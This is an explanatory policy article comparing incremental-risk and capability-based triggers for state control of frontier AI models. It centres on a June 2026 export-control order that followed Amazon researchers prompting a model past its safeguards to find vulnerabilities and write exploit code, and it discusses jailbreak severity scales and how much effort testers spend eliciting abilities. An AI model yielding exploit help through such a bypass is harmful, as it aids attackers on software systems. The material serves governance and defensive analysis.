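# Incremental-risk and capability-based triggers for government control of frontier AI models

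## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models and the question it raised

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability that developers have reached. The abilities that make such a model useful to a programmer or a biologist can also help someone break into a bank's network or make a biological weapon, so some governments have begun to restrict models. State control of a model is a binding government restriction on who may have, use or release it, such as a licence requirement, a delay or a ban. A government that does not want to restrict every model needs a trigger, which is a condition that brings any model that meets it under control.

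Under an incremental-risk trigger, officials restrict a model only if it materially expands what an adversary could already do with other available tools. Under a capability trigger, they restrict a model because it has a sensitive capability at a set level, even if other tools have it too. A sensitive capability is one that could help cause grave harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The choice between the two triggers began to matter in practice in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department put two Anthropic models under export controls for 18 days.

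A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and together with its architecture they make up the whole working system. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that most leading American developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell hosted access, in which users send prompts over the internet and get answers back without seeing the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so nobody can withdraw access afterwards. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that keep users from reaching a model's dangerous abilities, and a jailbreak is a way of prompting the model to get past them.

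### From release to withdrawal and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. In its system card, the technical report accompanying the release, Anthropic describes them as "two configurations" of one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards included classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and pass those touching on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to an older, weaker model. Mythos 5 had some of these safeguards lifted and went only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme that gives defenders of important software early access to Anthropic's strongest models. In April the company had limited an earlier model of this class, Mythos Preview, to a small group because it considered no existing safeguards sufficient for wider release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026)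 noted that a public version followed in less than three months.

A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had worked with the government to test Fable 5 and had received approval to deploy it (iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). This account comes only from the company's side.

Researchers at Amazon, which is both a large investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud suppliers, were testing Fable 5 when they found a way to prompt it past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the government's reaction to a phone call on 11 June, in which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that the cyber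 capabilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's, were a worry. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

On Friday 12 June, at about 1 p.m., the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat". Anthropic did not comply. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with officials that the bypass was narrow and fell short of a full jailbreak, as Fortune (2026) reported. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI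 models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaches.

The licence requirement extended to foreign users inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, because US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and both models were offline by about ten that evening. It could do this because it hosted the models and the weights had never left its control. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, a letter sent three days after release could have stopped Anthropic from distributing it further but could not have retrieved the copies already downloaded.

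Lutnick relied on export-control powers, but lawyers dispute whether those powers apply to hosted models. Ten days earlier, an executive order had set up only voluntary testing of new models. The law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls extending export controls to AI models and to providing access to them "unprecedented".

The government eased the restrictions in two steps. In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 where the recipients were organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees, or Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that the restrictions on Fable 5 remained in place. The version with fewer safeguards therefore returned first, to government-approved users, while the version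 Anthropic had built to be safe for the public stayed unavailable. On the same day, OpenAI began releasing its next models, limited at the government's request to a small group of partners.

On 30 June the department withdrew all the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during routine coding. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick wrote in the letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He kept the power to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.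 Versions 5.1 and 5.2 have since succeeded Fable 5.

### What the government explained

In the letter of 12 June, Lutnick named one risk: that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models or obtain them by diversion. Bloomberg published the text on 16 June, and the Harvard Law Review essay notes that Lutnick did not explain in it which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It is also not obvious why a danger from a few named countries called for a licence requirement covering every foreign national in the world. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that it had received no specific details of the concern, only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak.

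Officials and advisers, most of them unnamed, gave the press further explanations that do not form a single rationale. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the fullest on-the-record account. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said the administration asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, Amodei declined, and the administration "reluctantly" imposed the controls. Sacks rejected the company's view that the jailbreak was minor, arguing that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. An unnamed official gave a different emphasis in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security, perhaps within weeks.

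Other explanations had little to do with the models' abilities. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported a senior official's complaint about how the company had responded to the concerns. A complaint about a developer's conduct would fit neither trigger. Semafor, citing one person, reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. The Washington Post, as Herrera and Nolan summarise it, found that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, after Anthropic had given more organisations access to Mythos. If that is right, Amazon's report may have been the occasion for the order more than its cause.

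An administration official gave Axios the nearest thing to a general rule. The official said that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that anything at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration. This rule works as a capability trigger set at the level of the best model of the day. In June 2026 it would probably have covered the same models as an incremental-risk trigger, since by the official's account no other model had passed the bar. The two triggers would give different results once several companies sold models at Mythos's level. Another such model would then add little to what an adversary could get, but under the official's rule it would still need to go through the administration.

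The lifting of the order does not settle which trigger the government meant to apply. Between 12 and 30 June, the safeguards around Fable 5 and Anthropic's commitments changed, but the underlying model stayed the same, and there is no sign that officials revised their view of what other companies' models could do. Lutnick publicly attributed the decision to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded federal officials.

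In a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of the House of Representatives asked twelve questions. The fifth was whether the capability of concern was unique to any developer or model, whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same or a similar capability and remained unrestricted, and whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard. A government needs answers to the first two parts to apply an incremental-risk trigger. It could apply a capability trigger without them, but it would still have to explain why it had restricted one company's models and left equally capable ones alone.

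### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic did not deny that someone had bypassed its safeguards. In its statement of 12 June, it argued that the technique had found a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other publicly available models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. It later reported tests on several such models to support this argument. Katie Moussouris, the head of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions ordinary defenders ask. More than 80 security executives and experts supported the company in an open letter.

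If Anthropic's claim is true, an adversary who loses Fable 5 can find the same flaws with GPT-5.5, so the order denies that adversary nothing. Under an incremental-risk trigger, this is a complete answer to the order, at least as far as the reported bypass goes. Under a capability trigger, officials would need to know only whether Fable 5 can find and exploit software flaws at the level they have set, regardless of what GPT-5.5 can do. If GPT-5.5 turned out to be just as able, it would come under control too, so the fact Anthropic offered as a reason to release Fable 5 would instead be a reason to restrict GPT-5.5.

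Administration officials were not persuaded and maintained, according to Herrera and Nolan, that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. The officials may have been applying a capability trigger, but it is equally possible that they accepted the comparison with other tools and disagreed about the facts. Sacks described the jailbreak as a breach in the barrier between the consumer product and the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. If it did open the way to those abilities, the comparison with GPT-5.5 fails by its own standard, because Anthropic said at the launch that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world.

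Anthropic's defence therefore depends on how broad the bypass was. The company distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which release one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which release a whole class of harmful behaviours, and it maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. (Anthropic disclosed in its launch post that the UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one in brief testing before the launch.) This argument covers only Fable 5 with its safeguards working roughly as designed, and Anthropic never claimed that it covered Mythos 5. The same launch post warned that models of this class pose a substantial risk of "uplift to malicious actors", meaning help in causing serious harm that they could not have got elsewhere. Mythos 5 was therefore a candidate for control under either trigger by Anthropic's own description. The dispute was about Fable 5, which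 had stronger safeguards, but Lutnick's order of 12 June treated the two models alike.

### Two theories of control

Three days after the order, the online magazine Tech Policy Press published *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026), an essay by Joseph Hoefer, a government relations strategist in Washington. The essay distinguishes two ways a government might decide that a frontier model warrants control. Under the "incremental-risk approach", a model warrants control if it materially expands what an adversary could do beyond what is already available elsewhere. Under the "capability-based approach", having a sensitive capability is enough, whether or not comparable capability already exists. Hoefer summarizes the choice as one between regulating net-new capabilities, meaning those that no other available tool provides, and "regulating capabilities period".

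Hoefer correctly places Anthropic's defence under the first approach, but paraphrases it too broadly as the claim that comparable models can already do whatever Mythos can do. Anthropic had made that claim only about what the bypass brought out of Fable 5. The error matters because the result of a government's comparison with existing tools depends heavily on whether it assesses the underlying model without safeguards or the public product with its safeguards and their known weaknesses.

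Hoefer does not choose between the approaches. The case for an incremental-risk trigger, as Hoefer puts it, is that restricting what is available everywhere burdens American firms and their allies while denying little to a determined adversary. The case for a capability trigger is that nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof of novelty may act too late. To judge whether a model offers anything new, an agency needs deep and current knowledge of everything else an adversary might use, and Hoefer doubts that the agencies making these decisions have it. A capability trigger is easier to administer, which could draw officials towards it whether or not it is the better rule. The government has no published standard for which test results lead to which restrictions.

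Hoefer expects an incremental-risk approach to keep controls "relatively rare" because it focuses on novel capabilities and exceptional cases. Hoefer considers the capability-based approach "potentially far broader", since officials could find something to call sensitive in almost any frontier model. Anthropic had similarly warned on the night of the order that a standard under which one narrow jailbreak justifies a recall would halt nearly all new releases by every frontier developer.

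Hoefer gives no count of models to support the claim, which rests on assumptions about both triggers that could be wrong. How many models a capability trigger covers depends on which capabilities the government lists and how high it sets the threshold. A threshold at Mythos's level would have covered very few models in June 2026, and more as competitors caught up. An incremental-risk trigger would apply rarely only if new models rarely went materially beyond all earlier ones. Frontier developers compete to build models that do, and if each new leading model also extends what an attacker can do, officials applying this narrower-sounding test could end up restricting one flagship release after another.

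## The incremental-risk trigger: what a model adds to existing tools

A short formula expresses the comparison behind an incremental-risk trigger. Let A stand for the tools and knowledge that an adversary already has, m for the new model, and R for the harm that officials expect the adversary to cause with a given set of tools. Officials put m under control if

R(A with m) − R(A) ≥ d

where d is the smallest increase they consider material. A is the baseline. Most of the literature calls the difference on the left marginal risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), distinguish it from absolute risk, which is the whole of R(A with m).

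In a simple breakdown, R is the number of attacks times the chance that each one succeeds times the damage that a success does. Uplift, which is how much using a model improves a person's success at a harmful task, changes only the chance of success.

The formula's first term is A with m, rather than m alone, because adversaries combine tools. Someone could plan an intrusion with a strong new model that refuses to write attack code, then get the code from a weaker model with poor safeguards. Williams and colleagues warn that models with complementary strengths may enable more harm together than any one alone. A new model can therefore raise R even if it scores no better than existing models on a test of the dangerous ability.

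### The adversary, the task and the size of the increase

Adversaries differ in the tools they already have. A foreign intelligence service has its own engineers and a stock of unpublished software flaws, while an amateur has a search engine and tools that anyone can download. Lutnick's letter of 12 June named military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Their existing tools are probably among the best that any adversary has, so a jailbroken consumer model would improve their chances less than an amateur's, though they could do more damage with a small improvement. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes the opposite case in its report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Its example of heightened marginal risk is a model that enables low-skilled people to build chemical weapons that previously only well-resourced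 states could build.

Officials also have to decide whether the task is a whole attack or one step in it. Suppose making a biological weapon takes a design step, which succeeds half the time, and a laboratory step, which succeeds once in a hundred attempts. A model that makes the design step certain to succeed raises that step's success rate by 50 percentage points, but it raises the whole attack's success rate only from 0.5% to 1%. A test of the design step alone would make the model look far more dangerous than a test of the whole attack.

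The size of d depends partly on the units. An increase from 2% to 6% is four percentage points, or a tripling. If a model raised the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic from one in a million to three in a million, that would also be a tripling, but it would be too small to meet any threshold set in percentage points. Officials who care about rare disasters therefore have to count damage as well as probability, and the estimates for that are poor. Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk generally easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are too rare to provide much evidence for estimating the total. Words such as "materially" do not settle how large d should be. OpenAI's safety policy refers to a "meaningful" increase in risk and Anthropic's to a "small" one, and as Williams and colleagues point out, a company would first have to establish what such a word means.

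R also depends on defences, and a released model reaches defenders as well as attackers. A model that finds software flaws looks dangerous if officials assume that defences will stay at their present strength. But if they allow defenders a few months to find and repair the same flaws with the model, R(A with m) may fall back towards R(A), or even below it. The unnamed official who wanted Fable 5 locked down until the government had hardened its own security was in effect relying on this difference. On that reasoning, an unchanged model could meet the trigger in June and no longer meet it by autumn.

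### Which tools belong in the baseline

The choice of baseline can reverse the result even when everyone agrees on the measurements. In an invented example, a certain kind of attack succeeds 2% of the time without AI, 5% with the best open-weight model and 6% with the new model. Officials have set the threshold for control at two percentage points. The new model exceeds it if the baseline is no AI, because it adds four points, but not if the baseline is the open-weight model, because it adds only one.

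Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish two baselines for measuring marginal risk. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming only the technology of 2023, and a post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found that developers were inconsistent in specifying which baseline they meant.

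A no-AI baseline consists of search engines, textbooks, ordinary software and human help. It shows what a model can do for someone who starts without AI, which helps in judging how dangerous the technology has become. But few real adversaries start without AI once capable open-weight models are free to download. Amazon's policy compares a model with "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". Williams and colleagues note that this might include other models, so even a written policy can leave the choice of baseline open. They also list a human baseline, which compares a model with people doing the same task.

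Fixing the baseline at a past date has a similar effect. The Frontier Model Forum reported in 2025 that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model's risk, before taking safeguards into account. A fixed date gives developers a clear and stable standard, but it can hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and it does not reflect changes in the real threat. If A never changes, R(A) is a constant, and the formula reduces to a threshold on R(A with m). Whether a model meets that threshold no longer depends on what other developers have released since, so the rule works as a capability trigger stated in terms of uplift. Only a baseline that is updated to include the tools now available gives an incremental-risk trigger in Hoefer's sense. With a moving baseline, however, a series of small increases can each stay below the threshold but add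 up to a large increase.

Some evaluators compare a model with the developer's own earlier one, as the UK's AI Security Institute did in 2024 when it tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This comparison is convenient because testers can run the same tests on both models, but it is a poor basis for state control. A company that has fallen behind may release a model far stronger than its last one and still add nothing to what adversaries can get elsewhere, while a leading company that releases often may never improve enough between models to trigger controls.

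Rivals' hosted models are closer to what the test is meant to capture, provided adversaries can use them. Williams and colleagues set out conditions under which one company could weaken its safeguards to match a rival's without increasing the risk of misuse. Adversaries must know about the rival's riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models. Williams and colleagues doubt that the first two conditions always hold and think the third probably doesn't. The same conditions matter to a government filling in A. A model that few attackers have heard of belongs in the baseline for a well-informed adversary but perhaps not for an amateur. A hosted model with strong safeguards counts only for the help people can get despite those safeguards.

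Hosted models also create a circular problem. Suppose no existing tool raises an attacker's success rate above 2%, and two American companies then release models that each raise it to 6%. If officials judge each model against the other, neither adds any risk and both stay unrestricted, even though the attacker's chances have tripled. Williams and colleagues describe a legal parallel in which a worker falls ill after exposure to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mining company could argue that its precautions would have made no difference, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

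Using open-weight models as the baseline avoids the circularity, because no government can withdraw the copies already in circulation. Microsoft's policy explicitly includes them among the tools it uses to measure a model's added capability. An attacker needs suitable hardware and some skill to run a large open-weight model, so switching from a hosted model may be difficult. Open-weight models also trail the best hosted models by some months, so a new leading model can exceed this baseline by more than it exceeds its closest rival.

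An incremental-risk trigger exists because a restriction achieves little if the adversary can turn to something else, so A should contain the tools the adversary would still have after the restriction took effect. Those include open-weight models and foreign models beyond the government's reach, but not a domestic hosted model that the government could restrict at the same time. On this view, GPT-5.5 was a weak comparison for Anthropic to offer in June 2026, since the Commerce Department could have tried to restrict it as well. Anthropic had a better comparison in Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found.

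### Origins in the 2024 debate on open-weight models

The comparison entered AI policy through a dispute about whether developers should publish their models' weights. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that told the Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights. Some researchers warned that such models could give people information about pathogens that might cause a pandemic, while others pointed out that this information was already on the internet. Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues published a policy brief urging people to compare the risk of open models with that of closed models or existing technologies, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting convened by Columbia University.

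In February 2024 a group of 25 authors turned this advice into a method. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for analysing a possible misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
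4. Give evidence of the marginal risk that open models add.
5. Assess how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

In the formula, identifying the threat fixes the adversary and the task, existing risks and defences determine R(A), and the evidence of marginal risk is the result of the subtraction. Kapoor and colleagues allowed more than one baseline. An analyst could compare an open release with the present situation or with a hypothetical one, such as a hosted release of the same model, but could not simply assume that the hosted version was safe.

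Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies and found the analysis incomplete in six. In their view, those six could still be right, but none was enough to show that open models had increased the risk to society. They then worked through two cases themselves. The first was the use of open models to find software flaws. Attackers already had fuzzers, which feed a program unexpected inputs until something breaks, and free toolkits such as Metasploit. The researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search with open models, and they judged the marginal risk low. The second case was faked sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made these possible, but open image models made them much easier for non-experts to produce and could be tuned to depict a particular person. The researchers judged the marginal risk in this case considerable.

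The finding on software flaws was about the open models of early 2024, and the authors expected such assessments to change as models improved. Applying the same six steps to an open-weight model as strong as Mythos 5 would probably give a different answer. An agency that relies on incremental risk therefore has to keep repeating its assessments.

Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged that their method is not a complete guide to release decisions, because it provides no way to weigh a model's benefits against its marginal risk and cannot cover risks that nobody has foreseen. The formula has the same limits, since R counts only harm and officials can estimate R(A) only for attacks they have thought of.

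*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a July 2024 report by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions. The risk must be greater when a model's weights are widely available than when they are not. It must also be greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models too small to fall within the report's scope. Finally, future open-weight models must add to the risk from those already released, because a restriction is most effective before a model's weights are released.

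The agency had adopted these comparisons to answer the narrow question of whether open weights deserved special restrictions. Anthropic never released Fable 5's weights, so the comparison between open and closed weights, applied literally, would rule out any marginal risk from the model. Anyone who extends the idea to hosted models has to drop that comparison. The remaining comparisons, with other technology and with models already available, are close to Hoefer's test.

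NTIA also gave marginal risk a smaller role than an incremental-risk trigger does. It used the concept to avoid treating open models more strictly than other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It cautioned that distributing an unsafe open model was not wise just because equally unsafe systems existed, and it wanted the risks of both open and closed models managed. It concluded that the evidence at the time did not justify restricting open weights, but it did not rule out future restrictions. Its main recommendation was to monitor the risks, partly because researchers mostly study models after release, so evidence for restricting a model might emerge only once the model was available.

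### "Capability gain" in the jailbreak severity scale

The same comparison came up again in June 2026 in a proposal for grading jailbreaks. On the day the Commerce Department lifted its controls, Anthropic announced that it was drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It noted that the industry had no common way to describe how serious a jailbreak was, and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on one.

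Anthropic published an early draft in July. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Raters add up scores for four properties of a jailbreak:

- capability gain, meaning how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already within reach
- breadth, meaning how many different targets or types of attack it works on
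- ease of weaponization, meaning how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- discoverability, meaning how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

If capability gain is zero, raters ignore the other three factors and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, even if it works on many targets, takes no skill and is already public. Raters may raise the level that the scores produce, for instance when a single output is dangerous enough on its own, but they may not lower it.

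The baseline for capability gain moves as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw just before then, when by assumption no other tool could, would have given an attacker a great deal. The same behaviour today would give the attacker nothing, because every scanner detects the flaw. The draft's moving baseline therefore differs from the fixed 2023 baseline that Anthropic was using in 2025 to assess whole models.

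Anthropic stood to benefit from this way of scoring. In its own tests, every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration that helped provoke the order of 12 June. If those tests are right, Amazon's bypass would score at or near zero for capability gain, and the draft scale would classify it as minor, even though it led the government to restrict two models. The criterion may still be sound, but a government would want to run its own tests, or have a neutral body run them, before relying on the score.

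Anthropic applies an incremental test to some requests but not others. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, while vulnerabilities that other tools can already find fall into a lower-risk category. But the company aims to block all requests involving ransomware, other malware and the sabotage of power or water systems, even if another model would provide the same help, because it believes these abilities help attackers far more than defenders.

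In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that it resembles CVSS, which security teams use to rate software flaws, and grades a jailbreak by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. Capability gain was already in one company's draft and is now in an industry association's proposal. But both systems grade ways around a model's safeguards, so a government that adopted either would still need a separate rule for the model itself.

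### A model that only makes an existing attack cheaper

The definition is hardest to apply to a model that enables nothing new but makes a known attack a hundred times cheaper. Suppose a criminal group has $100,000, and each attempt at an attack costs $10,000 and succeeds 5% of the time. The group can afford ten attempts and expect half a success on average. If the new model cuts the cost of an attempt to $100 and the success rate stays the same, the group can afford a thousand attempts and expect fifty successes.

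The model does not raise the success rate of a single attempt, so it would remain outside government control under the two-point threshold in the earlier example. But the formula uses expected harm, and by that measure the model multiplies R by a hundred, so it meets the trigger unless d is enormous.

Some existing policies would lead to the opposite answer. Meta's safety policy, as Williams and colleagues quote it, reserves its critical risk threshold for cases in which a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". The attack in the example already occurs, so the model would not meet that threshold unless Meta built scale into the scenario, for instance by describing a simultaneous attack on a thousand hospitals instead of an attack on one. Hoefer's two descriptions of the incremental-risk approach also lead to different answers here. A model that makes an attack a hundred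 times cheaper materially expands what an adversary could do, but it has no net-new capability.

Most people who have worked on marginal risk would count it as added risk when a model makes an existing kind of attack easier or less expensive. Under Anthropic's draft scale, a jailbreak can get the top score for capability gain if it significantly accelerates experts' work. IT Brief New Zealand, a trade news site, summarised the draft as also covering techniques that materially reduce the expertise, time or resources a harmful task needs. NTIA warned that open models might increase the scale of cyberattacks enough to overwhelm the police. Kapoor and colleagues listed the falling cost of running models among the factors that would affect an assessment, and their example of faked sexual images was largely about an old abuse becoming easier.

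A hundredfold fall in cost will rarely produce a hundredfold rise in harm, though. The group may run out of worthwhile targets, or defenders may recognise the method after the first few dozen attempts and block it. The model may also make only part of the work cheaper. If writing the attack code is a tenth of the cost and laundering the proceeds is the rest, making the code a hundred times cheaper saves less than 10% overall. But people who could never have raised $10,000 can raise $100, so there may be more attackers, as well as more attacks that each can afford.

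For the same reason, an agency applying an incremental-risk trigger needs a baseline that includes what existing tools cost an attacker to use, as well as what they can do. If an open-weight model already lets the group attack for $200 an attempt, the new model only halves the cost, and most of the hundredfold fall came from a tool that no government can recall.

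## The capability trigger: what a model can do, whatever else exists

To apply a capability trigger, officials need a list of sensitive capabilities, a way of measuring each one and a threshold for each. Let L(m, k) stand for the level that testers measure for model m on capability k, and T(k) for the threshold on that capability. Officials put m under control if

L(m, k) ≥ T(k) for at least one capability k on the list.

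The formula has no term for A, the adversary's existing tools, or for the state of defences, so its result doesn't change when rivals release new tools or defenders fix weaknesses. Officials may respond to these changes by raising T(k), but that would be a change to the rule rather than a new finding about the model.

Because a capability trigger ignores what else exists, it can also miss a model that does nothing remarkable on its own but supplies a piece that existing tools lack. Nor does it catch a model that falls just short of the threshold on each of five capabilities, even if an attacker could use all five in one operation.

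### A trace of ability or a specified level

In the weak form of the trigger, the threshold T(k) is barely above zero, so any trace of a sensitive ability is enough to trigger government control. In the strong form, officials set T(k) at a high level and describe that level in advance.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules, has a ladder of cyber tiers that illustrates both forms. The lowest tier includes models whose help is only "equivalent to publicly available resources", which probably covers every general-purpose chatbot. A model reaches the highest tier if, with tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a stated goal. Microsoft's scale for chemical, biological,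 radiological and nuclear weapons starts lower still. Its "low" level, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey of twelve companies' policies, includes models that do not respond to queries about such weapons at all.

Hoefer's warning that a capability trigger could reach nearly every frontier model is a good objection to the weak form, but a much weaker one to a threshold at OpenAI's highest tier. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company first treated a deployed model as "High" in cybersecurity, the second-highest level, in February 2026. The company placed no model at the top level, "Critical", until GPT-6 Astra on 1 September. But Hoefer's objection still applies if a law names the capability and lets officials choose the level, because they could then use the weak form whenever it suited them.

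Even a carefully worded threshold needs judgement. OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and the main examples it published for Astra were attacks on one browser and one operating system. Anthropic had a similar difficulty with biology. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 treats the underlying model as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons, but not as having crossed the higher threshold for novel ones. The company calls this judgement much less clear than for earlier models, and thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

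### How hard testers try, and with what tools

How capable a model appears depends on how much effort testers put into drawing out its abilities, which evaluators call elicitation. Someone who types plain questions into a chat window will get less out of a model than a team that refines its prompts for weeks, lets the model retry thousands of times or trains it further on the task. A successful test proves that the model can do the task, but a model may fail only because the testers stopped too early. OpenAI therefore treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what users may later achieve. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that outsiders may put significantly more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company puts into assessing them.

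*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that nine of the twelve policies in December 2025 had capability thresholds, but only seven included a commitment to full elicitation, which means trying to bring out everything a model can do during testing. The other two, from Magic and xAI, had thresholds without this commitment. If a government copied their approach, a model could count as below the threshold because nobody had tested it properly.

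Officials also have to decide whether an unclear test result should trigger control. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded that Astra had reached that level. A trigger that required proof would have left Astra uncontrolled for those 25 days, whereas one that applied unless testers could rule out the capability would have covered it from 7 August. The second rule gives developers a reason to test thoroughly, because poor tests cannot rule out a capability, but it will also bring some models under control because of uncertainty alone.

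The software around a model matters as much as the testers' patience. A model that only produces text cannot scan a network, but it can direct a program that does. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and GovAI, use the term "non-model gains" for improvements in ability that come from outside the trained model. They describe three main sources:

- **Inference gain** comes from spending more computing power while the model works on a task. With one such technique, a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, performed on a par with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.
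- **Systems gain** comes from tools, elaborate prompting and software that coordinates several copies of a model. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown software flaw.
- **Asset gain** comes from restricted resources that the developer lacks, such as classified data on undisclosed vulnerabilities or unpublished pathogens.

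Asset gain matters for the order of June 2026 because the foreign military intelligence users named in Lutnick's letter are among the few people likely to hold such assets. Anthropic could test Mythos 5 with every public tool and still not learn what the model could do with an intelligence service's private stock of software flaws. A government laboratory could get closer by testing with its own secret data, although Goemans and colleagues caution that results from one set of restricted assets are hard to generalise to another.

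These gains mean that a model can cross a threshold after release without any change to its weights. Someone may find a better way to organise its work, and others can easily copy the method once it is public. A single test before release is therefore weak evidence that a model will stay below the threshold. However, Goemans and colleagues note that most systems built on frontier models do not meaningfully advance the frontier of ability, and they want other forms of governance to complement model testing, not replace it.

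They also report that developers increasingly try to establish what an actor with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, rather than the most it could ever do. This would be an improvement for a state trigger, because testers would know when they had done enough. But officials would first have to choose the actor. A well-funded team with a year to spend will get more out of the same model than an amateur with a weekend, so a capability trigger needs an assumed adversary almost as much as an incremental-risk trigger does.

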